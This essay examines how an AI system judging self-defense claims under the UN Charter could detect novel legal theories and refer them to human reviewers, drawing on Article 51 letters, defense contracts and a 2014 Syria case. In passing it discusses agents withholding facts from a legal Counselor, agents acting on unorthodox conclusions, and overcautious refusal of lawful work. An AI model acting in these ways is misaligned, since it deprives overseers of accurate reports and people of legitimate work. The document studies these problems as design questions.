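# Detecting novel self-defense theories and routing them to human reviewers

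## Self-defense claims and the idea of referring new ones to people

International law forbids states to use armed force against one another but makes an exception for self-defense. A government that relies on the exception has to make a legal argument that its particular use of force qualifies, and that argument is a self-defense theory. Most theories repeat arguments that governments have made many times. Occasionally a government makes a new one, and other states, courts and scholars may need years to form a view of it.

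AI systems are coming closer to having a role in governments' decisions to go to war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. An autonomous system could start hostilities by responding on its own to an event such as a cyber attack, or a decision-support system could give predictions and recommendations to leaders who make the final decision.

Suppose a government wants such a system to refuse unlawful uses of force. The system compares each claim of self-defense with a reference corpus, a fixed collection of treaties, judgments, state letters and commentary. Eventually somebody will present a novel theory, meaning one the corpus does not contain. The system could reject the argument, accept it, or make a referral, which means stopping and sending the argument to a human reviewer.

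### The law of self-defense in outline

The rules come from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization, and from customary international law, the unwritten rules formed by what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the organization's purposes. Under the exception in Article 51, a member state that suffers an armed attack keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Security Council has done what is necessary to keep the peace. The state must report its action to the Council at once. These reports, called Article 51 letters, form a public record of the theories that governments have put forward.

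The right to self-defense under Article 51 depends on what counts as an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that an armed attack is a use of force of serious scale and effects. On that view, a minor border clash may break Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to fight back under Article 51. The United States does not draw this distinction. The international lawyer Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the US military manual treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as covering the same acts.

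The legality of a response also depends on its timing. Nobody disputes that a state may fight off an attack in progress. If the attack is over and nothing suggests another, a state that strikes after waiting too long commits a reprisal, which most lawyers consider unlawful. If the attack was part of a longer campaign, they generally accept a response that prevents the next attack. The hardest cases are those in which no attack has begun. The argument there is about imminence, because some states and scholars would let a government act first if an attack is imminent.

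The classic statement of imminence comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In 1837 American sympathizers were using it to carry men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, who held an island in the Niagara River. On the night of December 29 a Canadian force crossed into the United States, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. Britain pleaded self-defense. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered on April 24, 1841 that the plea required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that even then the Canadian force must have done nothing excessive. *Debate*, Forcese's chapter on the correspondence, quotes the passage in which Webster put the burden of proof on Britain, as the government that had used force.

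Later lawyers turned Webster's words into a general test for striking first, though they still disagree about whether the Charter permits it. Roscini would read the test very strictly, so that the attack must be unavoidable and so near that no time remains to try anything else. He argues that states have no right to act against an attack that is merely possible, because neither the text of Article 51 nor general state practice supports one.

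Even a state under attack must respect two further limits. The first, necessity, means that it has no adequate alternative to force. Negotiation, economic sanctions and police work are all alternatives, but the state need not have tried them if it could reasonably foresee that they would fail. Delay can be evidence that force was unnecessary. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the American measures began months after the government of El Salvador had beaten back the rebel offensive that was supposed to justify them.

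Proportionality means using no more force than defense requires. Some lawyers measure it by comparing the response with the attack. The ICJ seemed to do this in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, when it found that the United States had responded disproportionately to a mine of unknown origin by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The mine had badly damaged a US warship but killed nobody. Most scholars, including Roscini, compare the response with the aim of stopping the attack. On this view, a small attack might justify a large response if nothing smaller would end it, and the size of the response is evidence of whether the state was really defending itself. Both limits apply for as long as the fighting lasts, so a response that starts out lawful can become unlawful.

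Another old dispute is over whether an armed group with no state behind it can commit an armed attack. Article 51 does not help much, because it specifies the victim (a member state) but not the attacker.

An AI system cannot settle these disputes by looking them up, but it can recognize them because a good corpus contains the arguments on each side. For example, the claim that a government may strike first against an imminent attack is contested but well known.

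### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

The proposal to build refusal into AI systems is called law-following AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, should serve the people they work for only within the law. The agents should refuse illegal orders, as well as illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They also argue that the law should require developers to build agents this way in high-stakes settings, especially in government.

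Government comes first because the usual penalties work badly there. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and a president can pardon crimes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which collects discussions among more than forty scholars, adds that an agent built only to do what its user intends would by default have no conscience and no fear of prison or disgrace. Some human officials refuse unlawful orders because of that fear or their conscience. A government that replaces those officials with obedient software loses this check unless someone designs a substitute.

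O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story in which a team of AI agents, acting on a president's order, hacks a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge. Carrying out that order is murder, and a law-following agent would easily recognize it. An order to bomb another country is harder to judge because it usually comes with a legal argument. If the argument is sound, the order is lawful, and refusing it could leave people undefended.

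Whether software can judge such an argument is disputed. Older writing assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, and Roscini doubts that anyone could do that for notions as abstract and context-dependent as necessity and proportionality. In response to the general worry, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that today's models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody needs to translate them into code. This is a good reply about the rules, but it helps less with judging the facts. A system may correctly interpret the rule that force must be the last resort and still have no sound basis for predicting whether one more week of negotiation would have worked.

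So far, more of this attention has gone to the law of war than to the decision to start one. The case study in the Lawfare proceedings concerns international humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces fight, including whom they may target and how much harm to civilians they may accept. Its warning that caution can be dangerous applies to the decision to start a war too. A weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target endangers the soldiers who rely on it.

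### The Counselor

O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, had already sketched how an agent might deal with doubtful cases. He is a lawyer and said plainly that he was no computer scientist, so the sketch is rough. An agent need not carry all of the law in its memory, he suggested, provided that it can tell when it faces enough legal uncertainty to ask for help. The help comes from a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer, though he expected that in the long run it would be at least partly automated. When the agent considers an action that would benefit its user, it proceeds as follows:

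1. If the action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it.
2. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives the Counselor all the relevant information, without slanting it.
3. The Counselor estimates the legal consequences, as though a fair tribunal were to hear the matter with every relevant fact in front of it.
4. The agent weighs those consequences against the benefit to the user and decides.
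5. If the action is neither clearly nor possibly illegal, the agent goes ahead.

O'Keefe made the fair tribunal in the third step imaginary because he wanted an agent that cares whether the act is lawful even if nobody will ever find out. An agent that only wanted to avoid punishment could hide evidence or corrupt the proceedings. O'Keefe also saw that an agent might withhold inconvenient facts from the Counselor to get a more favorable answer, and he left that problem open.

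The fourth step, weighing legal risk against benefit, is the weak one for uses of force. It is sensible for a doubtful contract, but self-defense law already includes that weighing, since necessity and proportionality determine how far the danger to the state can justify violence. An agent that received a doubtful opinion from the Counselor and then weighed the danger again would be counting it twice. A stricter version, in which the agent acts only if the reviewer accepts the argument, suits self-defense better.

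The second step raises a different problem, because O'Keefe's agent asks for help when it is uncertain, and uncertainty is a poor guide to novelty. A system might be very uncertain about a claim that involves the old dispute over imminence, even if its corpus covers that claim in full. It might also be quite confident about a new theory built from accepted parts. A system that has to catch novel theories therefore also needs to check whether its corpus contains the argument at all, however persuasive the argument is.

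O'Keefe made a similar point when a reader asked what a law-following agent would do about uploading a human mind to a computer, an act that no legislator has considered. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe answered that if nobody has deliberated about similar acts, that is a sign of uncertainty and counts against going ahead, perhaps decisively. In effect, the AI waits by default while the question has no answer.

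O'Keefe and colleagues say that AI agents should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, and they mention hard cases. But they argue that consulting a lawyer on every legal question would slow the agents so much that few people would want law-following AI. If a hypothetical agent met 1,000 legal questions a day, and each took a lawyer half an hour, referring them all would require 500 hours of legal work daily, or more than sixty lawyers working eight-hour days. If the agent referred one question in a hundred, a single lawyer could handle them in five hours.

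O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to answer most of the remaining questions, either through the agent itself or through specialist "AI lawyers" that work at the same speed. That seems reasonable for routine law, but it is less reassuring for a novel self-defense theory, because an AI lawyer that relies on the same corpus has the same gap. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about agents that reason their way to radically unorthodox conclusions and then act on them. As one remedy, they consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, but they concede that this helps little where courts seldom rule on the law that binds a government. Self-defense is such a field, and even when a case is brought, the judgment can come late. The ICJ decided *Oil Platforms* some fifteen years after the attacks.

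The efficiency argument is also weaker here than in everyday law. Governments rarely go to war, and half an hour of a lawyer's time is a small burden compared with the harm of an unlawful war. However, a government may not have half an hour to spare before it must act.

### Four ways in which a theory can be new

A self-defense theory can be missing from the corpus for different reasons.

- It may assert a new rule, as when a government first claims a right to strike a threat that is only possible and not yet imminent.
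- It may extend an old rule to a new kind of actor, as when a state invokes Article 51 against an armed group abroad on the ground that the government there is unwilling or unable to stop it.
- It may combine old rules in a new way. In an invented example, a state adds together small attacks on three of its allies, none of them an armed attack taken alone, and claims collective self-defense against the total.
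- It may apply an old rule to new facts, as when a state treats the disabling of its power grid by computer code as an armed attack.

Several of these examples are no longer new. Lawyers have argued about preventive strikes and armed groups for decades, and a corpus built today would contain both debates. Whether a theory is novel depends on the collection of texts it is compared with, so the same theory can be novel for one system but not for another.

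Some of the four kinds are also harder to notice than others. A new rule should stand out because nothing in the corpus directly supports it, but a new combination may be missed because a search on each of its parts will find plenty of support. New facts can instead lead to too many referrals. Every attack has a date, a place and a weapon that no earlier case shares exactly, so a system that treated each difference as novel would refer every case. It has to work out which differences could change the legal answer, and that already requires legal judgment.

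None of this makes a novel theory unlawful. The drafters of the Charter wrote in general terms, which cover cases they never imagined. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. A state attacked by some new means keeps its right of self-defense. Customary law can also change when states act on a new claim and enough others come to accept it as law. A system that rejected every unfamiliar argument would keep applying the law as it stood on its cut-off date, after which new material enters the corpus only by deliberate decision.

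Finding an argument in the detector's corpus also doesn't show whether the argument is right. The theory of preventive war, for example, is old and well documented, but Roscini finds no basis for it in the Charter or in general practice.

Still, an unfamiliar claim deserves some caution, because force is forbidden unless the self-defense exception applies. In 1841, Webster expected the government that had used force to prove its case, and a government with a new theory can fairly bear the same burden. It should get a hearing, before it uses force if time allows.

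### Detection, reviewer and time

Armed forces already use AI for other tasks related to these decisions. Roscini discusses Israel's Iron Dome, which analyzes incoming threats and helps time interceptions, and the American program Project Maven, which identifies objects of interest in drone and surveillance video. According to Erskine and Miller, contractors have reportedly tested systems meant to predict an adversary's attacks. These tools look for attacks and attackers, whereas a detector of novel theories would have to read a government's legal argument and compare it with what other governments have argued.

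The literature on law-following AI offers proposals and open problems for that task. *Law-Following AI 1* lists, among the problems researchers had yet to solve, how to get an agent to recognize legal uncertainty without rewarding it for staying ignorant of the law. Three years later, O'Keefe and colleagues still included in their research agenda the question of how an agent should decide what is lawful. They note that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already instruct their models to respect the law, but that it is unclear how well the models do so. These works do not settle whether an armed force or a laboratory already runs a system that detects and refers novel self-defense theories, and a military that had one might well keep it secret.

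Building such a system would raise three questions. The first is how it can distinguish novel theories from familiar ones without overwhelming reviewers with claims that the corpus already covers.

The second question is who the reviewer should be. A lawyer inside the government is readily available and has access to the secret evidence, but works for the people who want to use force. O'Keefe and colleagues touch on the same difficulty when they ask whether an agent in the American executive branch may refuse an interpretation of the law that the president has adopted, since the president has authority to interpret the law for that branch. An outside panel would be more independent, but it would have to be found, briefed and trusted with intelligence.

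The third is time. Webster's test permits a state to strike first only when it has no time to deliberate, but a human reviewer needs time to deliberate. If the attack is real and minutes away, people may die while the system waits for its reviewer, but acting without review may start a war based on an argument that nobody has checked.

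## The reference corpus: Article 51 letters and the choice of a cut-off date

A system can recognize a self-defense theory as new only if somebody has collected the old ones. Article 51 letters are the obvious place to start, since a government that reports its use of force usually gives at least some reason for it. The UN keeps no complete list of these letters, so scholars have made their own. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green 2015) notes that the UN's digest of Security Council practice runs years behind and does not usually separate reports of self-defense from other mentions of the subject.

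### Three lists of letters

The largest collection of Article 51 letters is the Harvard catalogue, which Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) published with their paper *Quantum of Silence*. Anyone can download it as a spreadsheet or search it by field, for example to find every letter in which a state blamed the threat on an armed group.

Green, an international lawyer, built a smaller dataset with his research assistant, Bethany Lucas, and studied the letters in more depth. He keeps the full dataset himself, but his article gives the totals.

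Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws keep a running table, *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020), on the website for their handbook, *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. It is the most convenient of the lists for comparing arguments because its entries quote the passages where states gave their reasons.

| List | Period | Size | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|---|
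| Lewis and colleagues | October 1945 to December 2018 | More than 400 communications | Sender, date, who allegedly made the threat, and other searchable fields |
| Green | January 1998 to December 2013 | 200 reports | Unpublished; the article analyzes frequency, region, timing, length and content |
| The Procedure of the UN Security Council | The UN's early years to January 2020 | 100 cases | Sender, date, quoted passage, UN document number |

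The sizes differ partly because the compilers count different things. Between January 1999 and May 2002, Iraq sent the Council 103 letters about American and British aircraft in its airspace. Green counts every one, so Iraq accounts for more than half of his total. In *A historical overview of reporting under Article 51*, which accompanies the table, Sievers and Daws (2021) credit Iraq with a single report and treat the 48 letters that Argentina and the United Kingdom sent during the 1982 Falklands war as two cases.

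Other differences are harder to explain. Green found no reports in 2011 or 2012 and eight in 2013. The table has two Sudanese letters from April 2012 that cite Article 51, and nothing for 2013. This may be partly because Green includes letters in which a state only reserves the right to defend itself later. In one of these, from January 2013, North Korea announced that it would strengthen its nuclear deterrent. Sievers and Daws look for reports of action already taken, but they concede that it is sometimes hard to tell a report from a warning, and they include some ambiguous letters. Anyone building a corpus should therefore merge the lists and keep the original letters, so that a reviewer can check what a government wrote.

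A fourth project, which Forcese describes in *About this Project*, comes closer to what a detector needs. Its dataset groups state documents by incident and codes them for the concepts of self-defense law that each state used. Its coverage is narrower because it includes only a selection of incidents, but a system that compares arguments would need this kind of coding for every letter.

None of the three lists of letters goes past January 2020. Mexico (2025), in a position paper sent to the UN on January 10 of that year, counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021. That is almost twenty a year, compared with about six a year in Green's figures once Iraq's airspace letters are removed. The comparison is rough because Mexico does not explain what it counted as an invocation. Still, a corpus made only from the existing lists would lack what may be the busiest years on record.

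Other publications could fill some of the gap. For example, *Digest of state practice* (Nessa, Kleczkowska and Hasar, 2024) covers the first half of 2024. In *The United Nations in Hindsight* (Just Security, 2025), Security Council Report, an independent think tank, proposes that the UN secretariat build a public database and update it as letters arrive.

### What the letters leave out

Even a complete set of letters would miss some theories, because governments do not always send one. In May 2025 India carried out Operation Sindoor, an attack on Pakistani territory that followed a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir. Indian officials publicly used the language of self-defense, but according to Just Security, India sent the Council no formal communication about the operation.

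Other governments justify their use of force without citing Article 51. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and its foreign minister wrote to the Council four days later that Israel had acted to thwart "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks". He did not cite Article 51. In July, Thailand and Cambodia each wrote about the fighting on their border. Thailand cited Article 51, but Cambodia claimed self-defense without mentioning it. A search for "Article 51" would find only the Thai letter.

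Sometimes a state makes its legal argument in a document that isn't addressed to the Security Council. On September 2, 2025, the United States struck a boat in the Caribbean that it said was trafficking drugs. In a report to Congress, President Trump invoked self-defense and the unwilling or unable doctrine, arguing that some states in the region could not or would not deal with the threat. A week later Israel struck Hamas leaders in Qatar and justified the strike in a joint statement by its prime minister and defense minister.

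A government can also use force and say nothing. In January 2019 Israel's outgoing army chief told *The New York Times* that Israel had hit targets of Iran and its allies in Syria and Lebanon "thousands" of times without claiming responsibility. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, cite this among the actions that states never reported. They also found that only eleven of the 75 partners in the American-led coalition against the Islamic State had sent letters citing Article 51. (Some of the 75 may have had nothing to report, since a partner does not necessarily use force.)

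The letters that do arrive range from a full argument to a few lines. When several states joined the campaign in Syria after 2014, the United States sent a letter with a developed legal argument, while Britain and France said little beyond the fact that Iraq had asked for help. Most letters are short, and only 26 percent of those in Green's dataset run to three pages or more. Germany's 2001 letter on Afghanistan did little more than notify the Council that Germany was acting in self-defense. Eritrea wrote eleven pages about its war with Ethiopia in 1998 but only one line about its own military response. Only three of the 200 reports mention proportionality, and only Iran, in a 2001 report, made a real attempt to show that it had respected that limit.

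A three-line Article 51 letter may contain no theory to compare with a new one. A language model could easily write the missing argument, and it might be plausible, but the corpus would then attribute to a government a position it never took. Where a state gave no argument, the entry should be blank. Public statements, speeches and reports to parliaments also belong in the corpus, filed with the letters under the same incident and marked with their source.

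### Whether silence means acceptance

Most letters receive no public answer from other states, and the Security Council seldom gives one either. Green found that no formal decision of the Council between 1998 and 2013 referred to a self-defense report. The Council's annual reports for 2020 to 2023, which Mexico cites, list 22 letters that the Council did not discuss at any meeting.

Lawyers disagree about what it means when other states don't answer an Article 51 letter. The answer affects customary law, which needs other states' acceptance to change. It also affects how treaties are read, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice that shows the parties agree on a treaty's meaning. If silence counts as agreement, a state can change the law by sending letters that nobody answers.

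Scholars have often read silence in this way. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) lists military actions where scholars have given legal weight to the lack of protest, from Israel's 1976 raid at Entebbe airport in Uganda to the campaign in Syria. It finds that these scholars are usually defending a wider right to use force.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and drafts international law, said in its 2018 conclusions on customary law that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law. This applies only if the states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. They must also have known of the practice and had enough time to respond.

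Mexico argues that most states do not meet those conditions. The UN does not circulate the letters to all its members, and a diplomat who wants one must already know what to look for. Many delegations also lack the staff for the search. Mexico therefore denies that silence has made the "unwilling or unable" doctrine law. It accepts that a new reading of Article 51 is possible in principle, but says the reading would have to reflect the agreement of the Charter's parties and gain widespread acceptance, a standard that a few letters from a few governments fall far short of meeting.

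Other states, including the United States, Canada and Australia, have used the doctrine and treat it as part of the law. A lawyer can cite their letters as state practice. At an informal Council meeting on self-defense in February 2021, Australia supported the doctrine without conditions. Austria supported a narrower version that applies only if the host state shelters or substantially supports the group, or cannot stop it because it lacks control of the territory. Mexico and China rejected the doctrine. Mexico warned that the letters must not become "blank cheques" for force, according to the chair's summary circulated by the United Nations (2021).

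Mexico's argument about access is convincing for an obscure letter about a border raid. It is weaker for a large war, because foreign ministries would know that a coalition is bombing Syria without searching UN documents. But a government may know of a war without knowing the legal theory behind it, or may keep quiet because it depends on the state that is fighting or dislikes the target. *Quantum of Silence* allows for such cases by proposing a strong but rebuttable presumption that silence alone is not acceptance. This seems a sensible rule for a corpus too.

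States have also objected more often than accounts of their silence suggest. Syria and Iraq protested repeatedly against operations on their territory. Sievers and Daws record Brazil telling the Council in 2018 that the practice of a few states cannot change the Charter's rules on force. Since 2022 Mexico has asked a UN committee on the Charter to discuss Article 51. The committee works by consensus, and Mexico says that a minority of members, all of which have invoked the doctrine, have kept the subject off its agenda.

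### Recording who asserted, accepted and rejected a theory

The dispute over silence affects how a detector should judge whether a theory is well established. If it counted similar letters, it would rank Iraq's claim about its airspace highest in Green's dataset, because Iraq sent essentially the same argument 103 times. Repetition by one government isn't evidence that anyone else agrees. A government that expected to need a theory could also manipulate the system by putting the theory in several letters beforehand to make it look familiar.

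The corpus should therefore record separately who has asserted a theory, who has accepted it and who has rejected it. For example, Turkey asserted self-defense for its strikes on Kurdish armed groups in Iraq and Syria in a series of letters from 2017 to 2019. Iraq and Syria rejected the claim in writing, so their names go under "rejected" with the dates of their letters. States that said nothing appear under neither "accepted" nor "rejected". A corpus with a single field for precedent would show only that Turkey had used the argument several times.

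Each label should name a state or a court, because one government may accept a theory that another rejects. The label also has to identify the version of the theory, since Austria's support for its narrower version does not count as support for Australia's.

These labels let the system separate whether a theory is new from whether it is accepted. A theory that any state has asserted in the corpus is no longer novel, and referring it as new would be a false referral. But if nobody else has accepted the theory, the system has no reason to treat it as lawful. The system's builders must decide in advance how it handles claims that are familiar but disputed. It could refuse them or ask a human to rule on the merits.

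### Choosing the cut-off date

A cut-off date deals with manipulation more directly, because a government cannot add a new theory to the corpus by sending letters after that date. It also makes the system easier to test, because everyone can know which letters the corpus contained when the system assessed a claim.

A builder could use the Harvard catalogue as it stands and set the cut-off at the end of 2018, or rely on the table and set it at January 2020. Either choice takes little work, but the system would then send reviewers any theory that first appeared after the cut-off, however often states had argued about it since. A later date would reduce these false referrals, but someone would first have to find and code several years of letters, and the corpus would include recent claims that other governments have barely had time to answer.

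Separate labels make a late cut-off date safer, because a recent claim can be entered as "asserted" with the other fields left empty. After the cut-off, reviewers could add a new letter the same way soon after it arrives, and record acceptance only when statements from other states or a judgment support it. They should also be able to add important changes quickly, such as an ICJ judgment that rejects a theory.

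### OpenAI's attempt to fix the law at a date

In February 2026 OpenAI said that its contract to supply AI models for classified work at the US Department of War (the Pentagon) fixed the applicable law at a particular date. The company and its critics disagreed about whether a reference to "lawful" use means the law on the day of signing or the law on the day of use. That dispute is relevant to choosing a cut-off date for the corpus, although the agreement deals with surveillance and autonomous weapons and its published wording does not mention self-defense or the decision to go to war.

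OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the contract's main clauses. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also will not take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities. The contract cites by its date, January 25, 2023, the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it says requires rigorous testing before such systems are deployed. On surveillance, it cites the Fourth Amendment and several statutes. On March 2 OpenAI announced added wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws.

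According to OpenAI's post, the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so any use must still meet today's standards even if the government changes the law or its own policies. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026), of the AI research lab Answer.AI, argue that the published wording does not achieve what OpenAI intended. In their view, a permission to use something for lawful purposes follows the law as it changes. Parties can avoid this with a freezing clause, which states that only the law in force at signing will govern the contract. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the published wording has none. They also read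 the sentence about the 2023 directive as describing current policy rather than making the directive a term of the contract.

They rely on several Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple had received free rail passes for life in 1871 as a settlement for injuries. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held that the railroad no longer had to honor them. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned savings banks whose contracts with the government required them to obey all applicable statutes. The Court held that this included statutes passed later. The change in the rules was valid, though the government might owe damages for it.

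The *Mottley* case does not fully rebut OpenAI's argument, because it concerned a law that became stricter, while OpenAI worries that the rules will become looser. A customer can promise to use a product more narrowly than the law allows, and a looser law does not by itself cancel that promise. Critics read the text as containing no such promise from the Pentagon, and their reading is hard to rebut. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. Howard and Versweyveld allow that OpenAI may have an unpublished freezing clause, though they doubt that a court would enforce one against the government.

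A contract for a system that judges self-defense claims would have a worse version of the same weakness. Governments disagree about what the Charter permits, so a promise to use force only for "lawful" purposes doesn't settle whose interpretation applies. If the customer's interpretation applies, a new opinion from its own lawyers could immediately expand what the contract permits. The contract would have to specify the corpus, its date, and who may change the corpus.

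Even then, the parties would have fixed only a collection of texts, and the law can change while a supplier keeps the same file for years. This is acceptable if the system uses the file to flag unfamiliar arguments, because a person then reviews them, but it is dangerous if the system treats the file as a final statement of what is legal.

### Company staff as reviewers

The OpenAI agreement also places people who might review a referral close to the system. OpenAI says its engineers with security clearances will help the government and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company controls and updates. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently whether the department respects its limits.

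Such staff would have advantages as reviewers because they could learn of a referral as soon as the system made it and do not work for the officials who want to use force. But engineers and safety researchers are not usually experts on the law of self-defense, and their employer has a commercial reason to keep the customer happy. They might also lack the intelligence on which a claim of imminent attack depends. OpenAI does not say whether these employees may block a particular use. The remedy it names for a breach is to end the contract, which might discourage repeated misuse but would probably come too late to stop a single strike.

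A company that insists on more control may lose the government as a customer. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

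The law is not settled. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different statute, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but in mid-November the ruling still stood.

The ruling is a serious obstacle to using suppliers as reviewers, because a reviewer who can hold up a use of force needs influence over the system. A government may allow some influence, as the Pentagon apparently did when it let OpenAI keep control of its safety software. It would have to allow much more before a company's employees could delay a military strike while they studied its legal justification.

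## Testing detection on the 2014 letter about Syria

The American air campaign against the Islamic State in Syria is a useful test case for a detector because governments and lawyers have argued about its legal basis since it began. In 2014 the group, which the United States and its allies called ISIL, held territory in both Iraq and Syria. The United States began striking it in Iraq on August 8. On September 22 it extended the strikes to Syria in cooperation with Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with support from Qatar, according to Security Council Report (2014). Iraq had asked for this help, but the United States did not ask Syria for permission.

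### The American argument

Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, reported the strikes the next day in the United States' *Letter dated 23 September 2014* (2014), which sets out her legal argument in two paragraphs. She began with Iraq, which had told the UN that ISIL was attacking it from safe havens in Syria. She then stated a general rule that states must be able to defend themselves against a threat from abroad if the government there is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks". Syria, she argued, had shown that it could not and would not deal with the safe havens, so the United States had acted.

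At the end she mentioned a separate operation against al-Qaida members in Syria known as the Khorasan Group. The operation was meant to address terrorist threats to the United States and its partners and allies, and she did not connect it with Iraq's request.

Power's general rule is the unwilling or unable doctrine. The American lawyer Deeks describes how it should work in *Unwilling or Unable* (2012). A state that has suffered an armed attack by a group based abroad must find out whether the government there is willing and able to suppress the group. If it is, the victim must leave the job to that government. Otherwise the victim may use necessary and proportionate force on the other state's territory without its consent. Presented this way, the doctrine restricts the use of force, because it makes the victim look for an alternative first.

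Critics say the doctrine leaves out the close link between an armed group and a state that the ICJ, in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, required before the group's attack could justify force in self-defense. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, note that the United States and Britain still pointed to such a link when they went to war in Afghanistan in 2001. Their letters stressed the Taliban government's support for al-Qaida. It was hard to accuse Syria of supporting ISIL, since its army was fighting the group. Corten (2016), in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test*, concludes that the American argument relied on Syria's "objective inability", meaning its failure to defeat ISIL.

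### The other governments' letters

Two months later, the British ambassador, Lyall Grant (2014), wrote to the Council in *Identical letters dated 25 November 2014*. He relied on the collective self-defense of Iraq and on Iraq's request for help. He mentioned strikes on ISIL strongholds in Syria but did not explain why the Syrian government's consent was unnecessary.

France's letter of September 2015 also does not invoke the doctrine. *Identical letters dated 8 September 2015* (Delattre, 2015) calls ISIL a "direct and extraordinary threat" to French security, recalls Iraq's request and cites Article 51. After the terrorist attacks in Paris that November, France told the Council that its action could now also count as individual self-defense, but it still did not invoke the doctrine.

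The Canadian diplomat Grant (2015) repeated the American rule almost word for word in *Letter dated 31 March 2015* and added that ISIL threatened Canada too. Bird (2015) wrote for Australia that Syria's failure to constrain attacks on Iraq showed it was unwilling or unable to prevent them. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Letters citing Article 51 sent to the Council in 2014 and 2015*, quote a July 2015 letter in which Turkey called the Syrian regime "neither capable of nor willing to prevent" the threats to Turkey.

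Germany made a narrower argument. In December 2015 it wrote that ISIL had occupied part of Syria over which the government "does not at this time exercise effective control". It also relied on Resolution 2249, in which the Security Council called on states to act against ISIL in compliance with international law. This argument would not apply to a small terrorist cell in a city that the government controls.

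Some of the support for the doctrine came late. In September 2014 Australia's prime minister said that the "legalities" in Syria were quite different from those in Iraq, and on October 6 Canada's foreign minister told the House of Commons that Canada had no legal basis for acting in Syria. Corten doubts that governments that changed their minds within a year did so out of legal conviction. By his count, only four of the fifteen states in the coalition that bombed Syria had explicitly invoked the doctrine at the UN: the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey.

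In *Identical letters dated 29 December 2015* (2016), a reply to Britain, Syria's ambassador called the use of Article 51 without Syrian cooperation a distortion of the Charter. He argued that a third country's request could not justify force in Syria, and that Resolution 2249 did not authorize any. Syria had been less clear at the start of the campaign. Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (2014) suggests that the Arab states in the coalition were probably relying on Syria's tacit consent, since they had never endorsed the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. If so, coalition members relied on at least two different legal theories for the same bombing campaign.

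### Whether the doctrine was new

Specialists disagree on whether Power's theory was new, so the test has no agreed right answer. Corten traces the formula to scholarly writing of the preceding few years, such as a 2006 set of principles from the think tank Chatham House. As far as he knew, nobody had used the formula earlier, although in the 1980s Israel and the United States had defended strikes on states that harbored terrorists.

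Deeks had already published evidence against this. She quotes Israel telling the Security Council in July 1981 that a state may defend itself if another state is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory" for attacks. She also quotes a 1996 letter in which Turkey's foreign minister defended operations against Kurdish militants in northern Iraq. The key sentence of that letter ends with the same thirteen words, from "unwilling" to "attacks", that Power used in 2014.

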